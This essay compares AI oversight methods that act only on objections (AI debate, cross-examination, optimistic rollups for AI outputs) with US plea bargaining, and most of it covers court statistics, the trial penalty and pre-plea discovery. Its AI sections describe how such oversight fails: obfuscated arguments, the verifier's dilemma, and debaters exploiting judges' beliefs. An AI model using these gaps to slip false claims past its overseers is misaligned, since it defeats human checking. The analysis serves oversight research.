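# AI oversight that depends on objections, and what plea bargaining shows about it

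## Oversight that acts only when someone objects

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and correcting their mistakes. Checking everything is expensive, and for the most capable systems it may be impossible because the people checking the work don't fully understand it. Some methods of oversight therefore let a claim stand unless someone objects. Examples are AI debate, rights of appeal against automated decisions, and challenge windows, in which a result becomes final if nobody disputes it in time.

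Criminal courts in the United States have come to work in much the same way. Nearly all convictions now follow a guilty plea, so in most cases no trial tests the evidence. The share in federal cases was 97.7 per cent in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials in Each Circuit and District*. The courts are therefore a large and well-documented example of what happens when objections become rare.

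These systems share five steps:

1. Someone makes a claim.
2. A time or place to object opens.
3. A party with the right to object uses it, or stays silent.
4. A judge examines what the party objected to, and nothing else.
5. Everything else stands.

An objection here is a formal challenge that forces someone to examine a claim, so private doubt doesn't count. The objector is anyone allowed to raise one, such as a defendant, an opposing AI system or a user. The judge is whoever rules on it, whether a court, a person or a weaker AI model. An uncontested claim is one that stands because nobody objected, whether or not anyone checked it.

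American courts take the fourth step seriously, even when a judge notices a fault that no party raised. A Maryland jury convicted Jeremiah Sweeney of second-degree murder, and Sweeney later complained that his lawyer had not sought to question all the jurors about one juror's unauthorised visit to the crime scene. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial on a broader ground, which Mermelstein, general counsel of the Missouri public defender, quotes as a "combination of extraordinary failures from juror to judge to attorney". The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order in *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025) because it rested on a claim Sweeney had never made. The Court returned to the point in May 2026, writing that federal courts have no licence to "sally forth each day looking for wrongs to right", as Bloomberg Law's *Justices Side With Trump in Immigration Judges Venue Fight* (2026) quotes it.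 Sweeney had gone to trial, so the rule is not limited to guilty pleas.

### One claim in three systems

In a hypothetical case, police seize eight packets of a drug, and an officer writes in the report that they weigh 52 grams in total. The law sets a heavier penalty above 50 grams. The packets actually weigh 6, 7, 5, 8, 6, 4, 7 and 5 grams, which makes 48. At the fifth packet, the officer added 6 to a running total of 26, wrote down 36 instead of 32, and carried the mistake through to the end.

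A plea bargain is an agreement in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Bargaining* explains that after the defendant admits the crime in open court, there is no trial and the case moves on to sentencing. In the case behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), Missouri charged Galin Frye with driving with a revoked licence, as a felony with a maximum sentence of four years. The prosecutor sent Frye's lawyer a letter with two offers. If Frye pleaded guilty to the felony, the prosecutor would recommend a three-year sentence with 10 days in jail; if he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, the prosecutor would recommend 90 days. The lawyer never told Frye, and both offers expired. Frye later pleaded guilty without an agreement and got three years in prison, and Missouri never had to prove to a jury that he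 had driven the car. The Court held that defence lawyers must, as a general rule, pass on formal offers of this kind, since American criminal justice is mostly "a system of pleas, not a system of trials".

In the drug case, the claim is that the defendant possessed more than 50 grams. The defendant can object by pleading not guilty and going to trial, where the prosecution would have to prove the weight and the defence could ask the officer to add up the column again. Instead, the defendant accepts the prosecutor's offer of a shorter sentence in return for a guilty plea. The judge must still make sure that the plea is voluntary and has some basis in fact, but the defendant's admission can supply much of that basis. The total of 52 grams becomes the official figure without anyone rechecking the addition.

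*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way for people to judge answers that they could not judge alone. Two AI systems receive the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument and can ignore everything else that could be said about either place. The method assumes that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues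 say that only experiment can settle whether that holds in a given setting. Debate is mainly a way to train AI systems. The judge's verdicts serve as rewards, and a trained system can afterwards answer without a debate.

In a debate about the packets, one AI system claims that they weigh more than 50 grams and writes out its eight running totals. A second system acts as critic, which means it looks for faults in the claim, and points to the fifth line. The judge checks 26 plus 6, finds 32 where the first system wrote 36, and rules for the critic without reading the remaining lines. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, call this form of debate cross-examination. One debater writes out every step, and the other either accepts the whole argument or points to one error. If the critic accepts, the judge has no disputed line to check, and the first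 system's total of 52 grams stands.

Blockchains, which are shared public ledgers on which computing is slow and costly, provide a version with a deadline. An outside computer does the work and posts the result, along with a short code that ties it to every intermediate value. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) describes how a dispute proceeds. A challenger repeats the computation, gets 48 instead of the posted 52, and objects. The two sides then compare intermediate values to find where they first differ. Both have 26 after four packets. They differ after six (40 against 36) and after five (36 against 32), so the error is in the fifth addition. The blockchain performs only that addition, 26 plus 6, and gets 32, so the party that posted 52 loses a deposit. If nobody objects during the challenge period, the 52 becomes final. The Ethereum project's guide *Optimistic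 Rollups* puts this period at roughly seven days. *opML* (2024) extends the scheme from financial transactions to the outputs of AI models, and *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) gives seven days as the typical window there too.

### Why designers choose it

The main attraction is that the judge spends time only on disputes. Human attention is so scarce that Irving and colleagues did not expect people to judge every debate even in training; they proposed a model that learns to predict the human verdict and handles most of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that cross-examination also cuts the work within each debate, to about 20 queries for an input of a million bits. On a blockchain, waiting for disputes avoids the need to attach a cryptographic proof to every result, which is the obvious alternative. Producing a proof can take more resources than the computation itself, even for jobs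 of moderate size.

Plea bargaining gives courts similar savings. In *Missouri v. Frye*, the Supreme Court declined to criticise plea bargaining as such, and noted that it conserves prosecutors' resources while defendants get better terms. A task force of the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, was much more critical in 2023, but it also credited the practice with efficiency, lower costs and certainty, according to Rutgers Law School's *Plea Bargain Task Force Report Urges Fairer Justice System*.

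AI oversight has a further reason to rely on objections, which concerns human ability more than cost. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that even an expert would find it very hard to evaluate the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly. Many tasks are also too loosely defined to leave out human judgement. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that a second, equally capable system scrutinise the first one's work. A person then has to settle only the last small point on which the two systems disagree.

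That person can settle it wrongly. People lean on prior beliefs that a clever debater may learn to exploit, and AI judges have their own problems, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports. But a false claim that draws no objection is never ruled on at all.

### What silence can mean

Accepting uncontested claims makes sense if silence is good evidence that a claim is true. *Optimistic Rollups* assumes this in a parenthesis, where it describes a batch of transactions that "remains unchallenged (i.e., all transactions are correctly executed)". The inference is often sound, as when the officer added correctly and everyone who looked could see that there was nothing to object to. But silence can also have causes unrelated to whether the claim is true.

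When nobody objects, it may be because nobody checked. Checking takes effort, and where cheating is rare, it almost always finds nothing. Researchers call the resulting problem the verifier's dilemma. As *opML* explains, there is no point in checking work you know is honest, but once people stop checking, cheating becomes worthwhile. The scheme needs only one honest challenger, but there may be none if each potential challenger assumes that someone else is checking.

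A lack of objections can also mean that somebody looked and could not tell whether anything was wrong. A defendant who has seen the total of 52 grams but not the eight separate weights cannot find the mistake. According to GBH's *The vast majority of criminal cases end in plea bargains* (2023), a report by the Boston broadcaster on the bar association's findings, police mistakes and misbehaviour often emerge only after defence lawyers gain access to material such as witness interviews. A defendant who pleads guilty before then decides without that material. In AI debate, a flaw can be hard to find even when every line is visible, because a long chain of research reasoning may be harder to search than a sum of eight weights. An obfuscated argument has many steps, with a flaw somewhere that neither debater can feasibly locate. Buhl and colleagues list the absence of such arguments among the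 key assumptions of their case for debate.

Finally, the objector may know that the claim is false but let it pass because the consequences of objecting are too severe. *Plea Bargaining's Uncertainty Problem* opens with several cases, including that of Weldon Angelos. In 2003 prosecutors offered him 15 years on drug and gun charges. He refused, lost at trial and was sentenced to 55. The extra punishment that a defendant risks by going to trial is called the trial penalty. Angelos's case shows how large it can be, but cases picked to open an article can't be used to estimate its usual size, and his conviction gives no reason to think he was innocent. A defendant facing a penalty that large may plead guilty to possessing more than 50 grams even if he is certain that the packets weigh 48.

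Someone who knows only that nobody objected cannot tell these cases apart. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 claims are false. If objectors challenge 90 of the false claims and 45 of the 900 true ones, 865 claims go uncontested and 10 of those, a little over 1 per cent, are false. The lack of an objection is then some evidence that a claim is true. If objectors challenge only 5 of the false claims and the same 45 true ones, 950 go uncontested and 95 of those, or 10 per cent, are false, the same share as before anyone could object.

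The important figure is therefore the objection rate, the share of claims that someone objects to, measured separately for false and true claims. The total number of objections is a poor substitute. The bad case above produces 50 objections in 1,000 claims, but so would a system in which objectors challenged all 50 false claims and no true ones. Fewer objections also give people fewer chances to discover how many errors there are. The bar association's task force made this complaint about the courts, saying that misconduct by police and government "often goes unchecked" because so few defendants reach the pretrial hearings where lawyers would contest it.

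A false claim can go uncontested because objecting is burdensome, information is missing, or people have little reason to check. These three causes may not all carry over from courts to AI. A debating AI system does not face prison for objecting, and its training rewards it for winning. A successful challenger on a blockchain collects part of the loser's deposit. But a debater facing an obfuscated argument may be as helpless as a defendant who has not seen the evidence, and a person with the right to appeal an automated decision still has to find the time to do so. Which of the three causes also affect AI oversight, and in which of its forms?

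## Why defendants accept a plea instead of contesting the evidence

In fiscal year 2025, 65,099 of the 66,662 people sentenced in federal court, or 97.7 per cent, had pleaded guilty. The other 1,563 had gone to trial. The rate varies by district. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, nearly 18 per cent of those sentenced in the District of Columbia had gone to trial, compared with only 40 of 10,416 in the Western District of Texas. These counts leave out defendants who were not convicted. U.S. Courts' *Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Method of Disposition* includes them. Of 74,684 federal defendants in fiscal year 2024, 67,902 pleaded guilty, 5,059 had their charges dismissed, 1,503 were convicted at trial and 220 were acquitted at trial. About one defendant in 43 went to trial, and 87 per cent of those tried were convicted.

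State courts handle far more cases, and trials are just as rare there. Texas Courts' *Felony Case Activity Detail* (2025) lists 104,346 convictions by guilty or no-contest plea in the year to August 2025, against 2,445 jury verdicts, guilty or not guilty. Drug possession cases produced 120 jury verdicts in 61,709 cases. In North Carolina, 498 of 26,079 felony convictions in 2024 came from jury trials, according to the UNC School of Government's *Highlights from the 2024 Sentencing Commission Statistical Report*. Jury trials were becoming less common before the pandemic closed courtrooms. The *2023 State-of-the-States Survey of Jury Improvement Efforts* (2023) estimates that the number in state courts fell from 148,558 in 2007 to 125,222 in 2019.

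A defendant can also avoid a trial without pleading guilty if the court dismisses the case. Texas courts dismissed about 32 per cent of felony cases in the same year, though the totals don't show how many of those defendants had contested anything.

### The defendant's calculation

Suppose a prosecutor offers a sentence of *s* days. If the defendant refuses, a trial ends in conviction with probability *p*, and conviction brings a sentence of *T* days. Fighting also has a cost *k* whatever the verdict, made up of jail time before trial, delay and legal fees, all converted into days. Contesting the evidence pays only if

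*pT* + *k* < *s*

or, rearranged, if *p* is below (*s* − *k*)/*T*. The longer the sentence after trial, the surer of acquittal a defendant has to be. And if *k* is as large as *s*, no chance of conviction is low enough: even someone certain to win does no better by fighting. Guilt enters the formula only through *p*.

Amy Albritton, an apartment manager from Louisiana, faced this choice in Houston in August 2010. ProPublica's *Busted* recounts that police stopped her car, which her boyfriend was driving, and found a white crumb on the floor. An officer dropped a piece into a vial of pink liquid, which turned blue, the colour that indicates cocaine. Prosecutors charged Albritton with a felony that carried up to two years. Her court-appointed lawyer told her she had been offered 45 days in the county jail, of which she would probably serve half. She told the Houston television station KHOU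 that she remembered the choice as "either two years' hard labor or 45 days in jail". She told the lawyer she was innocent but pleaded guilty within 48 hours of her arrest.

Two years is 730 days, so even a 10 per cent chance of the maximum means an expected sentence of 73 days, compared with 45 for certain under the plea. Counting only the sentence, contesting the charge would have been the better choice only if she put her chance of conviction below about 6 per cent. But the time she would spend waiting in jail also counts. When the county's prosecutors later stopped accepting pleas in possession cases before a laboratory report, defendants typically waited three weeks to see a judge. Adding 21 days for *k* lowers the threshold to about 3 per cent. If *s* is the roughly 22 days she could expect to serve, instead of 45, the threshold is close to zero.

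This calculation uses the maximum sentence, which she might never have received. Texas gives people with no previous convictions a right to probation for drug possession, even if they lose at trial. Albritton had an earlier misdemeanour conviction for drink-driving, so it isn't clear that the rule would have protected her. ProPublica examined 212 Houston convictions in which the laboratory later found no illegal drug, and 78 per cent of the defendants entitled to probation had still agreed to a deal that included time behind bars.

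The formula also leaves out the harm a conviction does after the sentence ends. Albritton served 21 days. By then her employer, who thought she had abandoned her job, had fired her and put her furniture out on the street. Her felony record then kept her from renting a flat, and for years from getting another job managing flats. If a criminal record is as bad as *C* extra days in jail, a defendant who pleads guilty is certain to suffer *C*, while one who fights suffers it only with probability *p*. With a 10 per cent chance of conviction and a three-week wait, fighting becomes the better choice once *C* exceeds about 54 days. Albritton had assumed that the punishment would end with the sentence, but once the later harm is counted, the plea that had looked so good was probably a bad deal.

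The laboratory tested the crumb in February 2011 and found no controlled substance. Prosecutors wrote to Amy Albritton in July 2014, but at an old address, and she learned the result only when reporters called her in 2015. In June 2016 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals set aside her conviction in *Ex parte Amy Albritton*, holding that a plea made without knowledge of the laboratory result was "unknowing and involuntary".

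Albritton's case is useful here because an objection would have worked. Nearly every American jurisdiction bars roadside drug tests as evidence at trial, so the prosecution would have needed a laboratory analysis to convict her, and the analysis would have cleared her. Her lawyer says the prosecutor also offered deferred adjudication, which might have let her wait for the result outside jail. Albritton says she never heard of the offer.

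### How large is the trial penalty?

Defendants who plead guilty receive, on average, seven years less than those who go to trial, according to an American Bar Association task force report covered in ABA Journal's *Plea bargaining reform urged by ABA task force in new report*. The gap can be far larger in individual cases. Weldon Angelos's sentence was 40 years longer than the plea deal he was offered.

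The seven-year average is hard to interpret, and it doesn't describe a case like Albritton's, where the maximum was two years. *In the Shadows* (Subramanian, Digard and colleagues, 2020), a review of the research for the Vera Institute of Justice, points out that people who go to trial differ from people who plead, and that so few go to trial that researchers struggle to find comparable cases. If serious cases reach trial more often, a simple comparison exaggerates the penalty for going to trial. It also exaggerates the penalty by leaving out defendants who were acquitted and so received no sentence. But many bargains reduce the charge, and a comparison of people convicted of the same offence misses that part of the discount, which makes the penalty look too small. A better comparison would be between each sentence after trial and the offer the defendant had refused, but courts seldom have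 a record of the offers.

The National District Attorneys Association (NDAA), which represents state and local prosecutors, denies that there is a trial penalty. Its *Response to the American Bar Association's 2023 Plea Bargain Task Force Report* (2023) argues that the biggest gaps between plea offers and trial sentences appear where the defendant's position was strongest, for example because a key witness had disappeared. This argument has some merit. If a conviction would bring ten years but the prosecutor has only a 30 per cent chance of getting one, an offer of three years reflects those odds, and the seven-year difference needn't be a punishment for going to trial.

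Innocent people often face weak evidence, so they tend to face larger trial penalties, according to DiFundo's summary in *American Bar Association's 2023 Plea Bargain Task Force Report*. A larger trial penalty is also a larger discount for pleading guilty. The largest discounts therefore go to defendants when the case against them would be most likely to collapse under examination, and each one who accepts leaves the weak evidence unexamined.

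Two of the association's other arguments are less convincing. It argues that because an acquittal penalises nobody, a conviction doesn't either. But a defendant has to decide whether to plead guilty before the verdict, when the possibility of a long sentence affects the choice whether or not anyone calls it a penalty. The association also says that judges alone decide the sentence after trial. They often do, but a judge can't go below a mandatory minimum, and the prosecutor chooses whether to bring the charge that carries it.

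### Waiting in jail

Detention raises *k* directly, and pleading guilty can be the quickest way to get out of jail. Comparing jailed and released defendants doesn't prove that detention leads to guilty pleas, because judges tend to hold people with longer records or more serious charges, who might plead guilty anyway.

In Philadelphia and Miami, defendants are assigned to bail judges almost at random, and some judges release many more people than others. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used this variation to estimate how release affects conviction in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*. Among defendants whose release depended on the judge they drew, release did not change the evidence against them, but it lowered the probability of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mostly because fewer of them pleaded guilty.

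Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, studied Harris County, which includes most of Houston. Detained misdemeanour defendants there were 25 per cent more likely to plead guilty than similar defendants who were released. A second comparison, which used chance differences in case timing, also linked detention to more guilty pleas.

The 212 Houston drug cases look like an extreme version of this. In 58 per cent of them, the defendant pleaded guilty at the first opportunity, and the median time from arrest to plea was four days. Among defendants who did have drugs, but of a different kind or weight than police had recorded, the median was 22 days. ProPublica concludes that innocent people often plead guilty faster. But these cases came to light only because the laboratory kept testing samples after guilty pleas, so we can't tell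 from them how many innocent people refused to plead guilty.

Detention may not have been the reason in every case. Inger Chandler, the prosecutor who reviewed the convictions, believes that most of the defendants thought they had drugs but had bought fakes, according to the BBC's *Why Harris County, Texas, leads the US in exonerations*. Such a defendant would have put *p* close to 1 and seen nothing to contest. That may well explain many of the pleas, since 162 of the 212 defendants had criminal histories involving drugs. It is a less plausible explanation for the other 50, and it doesn't fit Albritton, who insisted from the start that there was no cocaine in her car.

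### The lawyer's time

Defendants usually rely on a lawyer to object for them. Judges in Texas appointed lawyers in 226,575 felony cases in the year to August 2025, while defendants hired their own in 86,907. If an appointed lawyer has too many clients to investigate any one case, the defendant's right to object may be of little use. In one Georgia case, a client said he had not been driving the truck involved in an accident. His lawyer never investigated this, explaining that with so many cases, checking "every nook and cranny" would mean never getting anything done.

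That story comes from *The Shadow Bargainers*, a law review article that reports a survey of 579 public defenders in 13 states. But the defenders ranked their own caseload last among 24 factors that might affect the outcome of a negotiation. On a scale from one to five, lawyers with mostly misdemeanour cases gave it 2.13 and felony lawyers 1.87. The article attributes this to self-deception. That may be right, since good preparation takes time and few lawyers would like to admit that they skimp on it. But the survey gives no independent evidence of self-deception, and Subramanian and colleagues found no research on how defenders' caseloads affect plea bargaining. Overwork is a plausible reason why evidence goes uncontested, but it is the least well measured of the reasons discussed here.

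### Innocent people in an experiment

In real cases, researchers usually can't tell who is innocent. For *The Innocent Defendant's Dilemma* (2013), Dervan and Edkins set up an experiment in which they could. Students solved logic problems, some of which they had to do alone. Each participant was paired with another student who was secretly part of the research team. In some sessions, the planted student asked for help on the problems meant to be done alone, and most participants broke the rules by giving it. In the others, the planted student didn't ask for help. The experimenter then accused both groups of cheating.

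Each accused student could admit guilt and lose the payment for taking part in the study, or go before an academic review board and risk a worse penalty. Of the guilty students, 89 per cent took the deal, as did 56 per cent of the innocent ones.

Unlike court statistics, these figures show separate objection rates for true and false accusations. Students objected to 44 per cent of the false accusations and 11 per cent of the true ones, so going before the board was a fairly good sign of innocence. Taking the deal was much weaker evidence of guilt. If half of all accused students had cheated, 61 per cent of those who took the deal would be guilty, not much more than the 50 per cent among all the accused.

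The experiment shows that people will confess to something they know they didn't do under pressure far milder than a felony charge. But the 56 per cent rate can't be assumed to hold in the courts, because the experiment involved a few dozen students and a small payment, with no lawyers and no jail. Real defendants have much more to lose by admitting something they didn't do, which could make them refuse a plea more often, but they also have more to fear from a trial.

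### Objections short of trial

Defendants can challenge evidence without going to trial, mainly by filing a motion to suppress, which asks a judge to exclude evidence that police obtained unlawfully, for instance through an illegal search. A low trial rate would matter less if lawyers often filed these motions before a plea.

Nardulli's *Societal Cost of the Exclusionary Rule* (1983) examined 7,500 cases in nine medium-sized counties in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Defendants filed motions to suppress physical evidence in fewer than 5 per cent of them, mainly in drug and weapons cases. Prosecutors lost only 46 cases because of the rules on searches, confessions and identifications combined. Federal defendants had objected more often. *Impact of the Exclusionary Rule on Federal Criminal Prosecutions* (1979), by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that 16 per cent of the defendants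 whom prosecutors decided to charge filed some kind of suppression motion, and 11 per cent filed one based on the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The 16 per cent isn't strictly comparable with Nardulli's figure because it includes challenges to every kind of evidence, not only physical evidence. Even so, about five in six of the federal defendants never asked a judge to exclude anything.

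Newer counts are scarce. Judges in Texas ruled on 2,752 suppression motions in felony cases in the year to August 2025, about one for every 95 cases, excluding motions to revoke probation. The count includes only rulings, and a lawyer may file a motion and then drop it when the client accepts a deal, so the number of objections must be somewhat higher. The county figures also look unreliable. Tarrant County's *District Court Activity Report* (2025) shows seven rulings for 24,252 criminal cases, so few that clerks may not be recording them all.

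The rate of motions to suppress may be low because police conduct most searches properly, so it doesn't prove that lawyers are missing unlawful ones. Nardulli also found little sign that failed motions changed the bargaining afterwards, apart from some concessions after failed challenges to confessions. But these motions mostly concern how police got the evidence, and a lawful search can still produce a false record, since the crumb from Albritton's car would have turned the liquid blue whether or not the search was legal.

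### Do pleas follow the evidence anyway?

Many legal scholars would say that this overstates the importance of trials. In their theory, lawyers bargain "in the shadow of the trial". Both sides estimate the chance of conviction, multiply it by the likely sentence and settle near the result, so the evidence matters even if no jury hears it. In the earlier example, a defence lawyer who notices that the eight packets of drugs weigh 48 grams, not 52, can tell the prosecutor and get a better offer.

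If the sentence offered, *s*, equals the sentence the defendant can expect at trial, *pT*, the defendant can't expect to gain by fighting if doing so carries any burden at all. In theory, then, everyone should plead guilty, including the innocent, though those with strong defences will get shorter sentences. One would expect a plea rate like 97.7 per cent even if every offer were scrupulously fair, so the rate is not in itself evidence of coercion. Nor is it evidence that the records behind the pleas are correct, because weak evidence can lead to a shorter sentence without anyone having to correct the record.

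The bail studies are a better test, and they count against the simplest version of the theory, in which the evidence and the sentence after trial decide the outcome. In Philadelphia and Miami, releasing defendants before trial changed the outcome substantially, even though release changes neither the evidence nor the sentence after trial.

Public defenders disagree about what decides a negotiation. In the survey, those with at least eight years' experience gave more weight to the likely verdict and sentence. Those who stressed that clients were in custody, or would suffer lasting consequences from a conviction, gave more weight to what the client wanted. *The Shadow Bargainers* calls this bargaining "in the shadow of the client". Only 26 per cent of the defenders replied, probably the more conscientious ones. Their ratings show what they believe matters, which may not be what influences prosecutors.

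Prosecutors defend plea bargaining on practical grounds, as well as for its leniency and certainty. NDAA argues that trying any sizeable share of cases would overwhelm the courts, which is hard to dispute. If a tenth of the federal defendants who pleaded guilty in fiscal 2025 had insisted on a trial, the number of trials would have risen from 1,563 to about 8,070, more than five times as many. Even the bar association's task force, which wants a "vibrant and active docket" of trials (quoted in JURIST's *American Bar Association*, 2023), did not set a target.

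The argument that pleas follow the evidence therefore depends on how accurately lawyers estimate *p*. The surveyed defenders said they usually review the file but less often interview witnesses or visit the scene, even when doing so might help. When the police produced most of the file, a lawyer who only reviews it is estimating *p* without independently checking the police account.

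## What defendants do not know when they must decide

Lawyers can estimate the chance of conviction from the prosecution's file, but American defendants often have no right to see all of it before they plead. The main constitutional rules on discovery (the prosecution's disclosure of its evidence) concern trials, which few defendants reach.

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate a defendant's right to due process if they withhold favourable evidence that matters to guilt or punishment. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), it held that before a guilty plea, prosecutors need not disclose impeachment evidence, meaning evidence that casts doubt on a witness's credibility. The Court reasoned that such evidence helps make a trial fair, but that a defendant can plead guilty voluntarily without it. The Court also feared that early disclosure would lead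 to witness tampering, disrupt investigations and take up prosecutors' time.

As Turner and Redlich explain in *Two Models of Pre-Plea Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2016), *Ruiz* did not settle whether prosecutors may also withhold evidence that points directly to innocence, and courts disagree. The federal appeals court that covers Texas held in 2000 that a prosecutor need not disclose such evidence to a defendant who pleads guilty. Another appeals court suggested in 2003 that withholding it would probably be unconstitutional, and West Virginia's highest court ruled in 2015 that defendants are entitled to it during plea negotiations.

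George Alvarez, a ninth-grade special-education student in Brownsville, Texas, pleaded guilty to assaulting a peace officer. Video footage that surfaced four years into his sentence led the state's highest criminal court to find him innocent. He sued the city and lost. A federal appeals court held in 2018 that he had no right to exculpatory evidence because he had pleaded guilty. *Unintelligent Decision-Making?* (Luna and Redlich, 2020), which recounts the case, adds that the prosecution had never collected the footage from the police. Alvarez's lawyer could therefore have read the prosecutor's entire file without learning that the footage existed.

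### Open and closed files

States can require more disclosure than the Constitution does. In an open-file state, prosecutors must share nearly everything relevant early in the case. North Carolina's statute covers the complete files of the police and other investigators as well as the prosecutor's own, so a similar rule should have covered Alvarez's video. In a closed-file state, prosecutors can withhold important documents altogether or until shortly before trial. When Turner and Redlich compared the two systems, Virginia protected police reports and witness statements from disclosure, and Georgia allowed prosecutors to wait until ten days before trial to disclose evidence. A deadline tied to the trial date does not help someone who pleads guilty within days of arrest, as many of the Houston drug defendants did, because there is no trial.

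According to Luna and Redlich, 18 states had open files by 2019, but only 11 had statutes specifying what prosecutors must disclose before a plea. New York, which had some of the most restrictive rules in the country, changed its law that year to require prosecutors to hand over their material three days before a plea offer expired.

Supporters of open files argue that innocent defendants need them most. A guilty person knows what happened and can guess what the police may have found, while an innocent one may have no idea why the evidence points to them. Opponents reply that innocent people rarely plead guilty, and that when they do, it has little to do with what the prosecutor disclosed. Figures that Turner and Redlich took from the National Registry of Exonerations give the opponents some support. Of the 1,575 wrongful convictions then on the list, 210 involved a guilty plea, and the authorities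 were found to have withheld exculpatory evidence in at least 21 of those, or one in ten. But the registry lists only errors that someone later discovered, and withheld evidence makes discovery less likely.

Between September 2014 and January 2015, Turner and Redlich surveyed prosecutors and defence lawyers in North Carolina and Virginia, neighbouring states with similar populations. The lawyers' answers indicated that defendants in North Carolina saw more of most types of evidence before pleading. Lawyers also said that open files reduced disputes over disclosure and sped up cases, and the survey found little sign of the danger to witnesses that opponents of open files predict.

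Open files did not appear to improve disclosure of some impeachment evidence, such as the previous convictions of prosecution witnesses. Lawyers also reported that even a complete file was often missing relevant information. Prosecutors can share only what the police have given them, and they generally have no direct authority over the police. The survey measured what lawyers believed they had received, which may differ from what existed. It could not establish whether defendants who saw more evidence made different decisions.

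### Does seeing the file change the plea?

Luna and Redlich tested this with 100 students, who played a defendant accused of robbery, burglary and malicious wounding. Half were told that they had committed the crime and half that they had not. Within each group, half read the whole file, including four items that pointed to the victim's estranged wife. She would collect a million dollars in life insurance, for instance, but only if he died before their divorce. The other half read police interviews in which those items and about half of the questions were blacked out. Everyone could either plead guilty to robbery and expect two to five years in prison, or go to trial with an estimated 65 per cent chance of conviction and expect 10 to 17 years if convicted.

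Thirty per cent of the students who saw the whole file pleaded guilty, compared with 40 per cent of those who saw part of it. There were so few participants that this gap could easily be due to chance.

Even if the gap is real, it came entirely from the guilty students and not, as reformers hoped, from the innocent. Of the guilty students, 14 out of 25 pleaded guilty with the whole file and 19 out of 25 without it. Only two of the 50 innocent students pleaded guilty, and the percentages imply that one had seen the whole file and the other had not. If disclosure affected pleas here, it led more guilty students to object. The experiment could hardly have found an effect on the innocent, since nearly all of them refused the deal anyway. By contrast, in Dervan and Edkins's cheating experiment, where students faced what they took to be a real accusation, more than half of the innocent ones confessed.

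Disclosure did change how students saw the case. Those with the whole file rated the evidence against them at 4.2 out of 10, compared with 5.6 for the others, and put their chance of conviction at 53 per cent rather than 64. Students who thought the evidence weaker were also less likely to plead guilty. Luna and Redlich conclude from a statistical model of these links that disclosure affected pleas indirectly. The effect of disclosure on how students saw the case is well supported, because students were randomly assigned to see the whole file. The evidence that those views then affected pleas is weaker, because students rated the evidence after choosing whether to plead guilty, and some may have adjusted their ratings to fit that choice.

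The arithmetic of the plea suggests why better information might make so little difference. Taking the middle of each range, the students were comparing 3.5 years for certain with 13.5 years if convicted. On sentence length alone, a trial is worth the risk only if the chance of conviction is below about 26 per cent. Seeing the file moved the average estimate from 64 to 53, which is still twice that. Disclosure can lower *p*, but it does nothing to the sentence after trial, and where the gap between the two sentences is wide, a defendant can learn a good deal about the weakness of the case and still be better off pleading guilty. (Most of the students refused the deal all the same, and nearly half of those who refused said it was because they were innocent. Nobody was going to send them to prison.)

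The experiment also fixed the offer in advance, so it could not show whether disclosure helps defence lawyers to negotiate a shorter sentence.

Disclosure rules may have more influence on prosecutors. In an earlier experiment, Luna and Redlich asked people to play the prosecutor. Participants who learned about *Ruiz* withheld more evidence, including more evidence favourable to the defendant, than those who had not heard of it, while those who learned about open-file policies withheld less.

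### Forensic software

Opening the prosecution's file helps a defendant only if it contains the information they need. When the evidence comes from software, much of that information may be held by a company or may not exist.

*(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024) draws on interviews with 13 public defenders and four specialists who had helped them. The interviews covered programs that match faces, locate gunshots or interpret DNA. Jin and Salehi found their interviewees through a defence lawyers' mailing list and personal contacts, and did not speak to prosecutors, laboratories or software companies. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how a challenge can fail, but they can't show how often this happens.

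A lawyer may not know that there is software to challenge. Several interviewees believed that police deliberately concealed their use of face recognition. The defence would learn only that an eyewitness had identified the defendant, not how police had found a suspect in the first place. In DNA cases, the wording of the report could reveal that software was used, but a lawyer might miss it. A traditional DNA report might give the chance that a random person would match the sample, say 1 in 5 billion. Probabilistic genotyping software, which laboratories use on mixtures of several people's DNA, instead compares two explanations of the sample. It might report that the result is 5 billion times more probable if the defendant and two strangers contributed than if three strangers did. A lawyer who didn't know the difference could mistake this for a traditional DNA result, which is much less open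 to dispute.

Once lawyers knew about the software, they often found that nobody had done the tests they needed. One lawyer asked a company for its bug reports and learned that there were none. Another had seen no study of a widely used gunshot detector in a big city, where tall buildings and traffic might cause errors. Developers or others with an interest in selling the product had done many of the existing studies. Police using face recognition might keep a screenshot of only the first eight of about 200 matches. Laboratories tended to run DNA software only on the prosecution's account of events. If the defence thought the defendant's brother had left the DNA, there would be no result for that possibility unless someone asked for one.

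Asking a laboratory to run a test again was risky, because some laboratories told the prosecutor about such requests and sought permission first, which gave away the defence's strategy. One defender said that if you reveal early that you have found a problem with the DNA, "the prosecutor is going to try to fix" it.

Companies also refused to disclose source code, working copies of their programs or even descriptions of how they worked, saying these were trade secrets. Companies that did let an outside expert examine their software could attach conditions. One interviewee described a confidentiality agreement that, read strictly, would have barred an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's consent. Requests for information could go unanswered until just before trial, while the client waited in jail. A detained defendant may therefore have to spend longer in jail to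 find out whether there is anything to object to.

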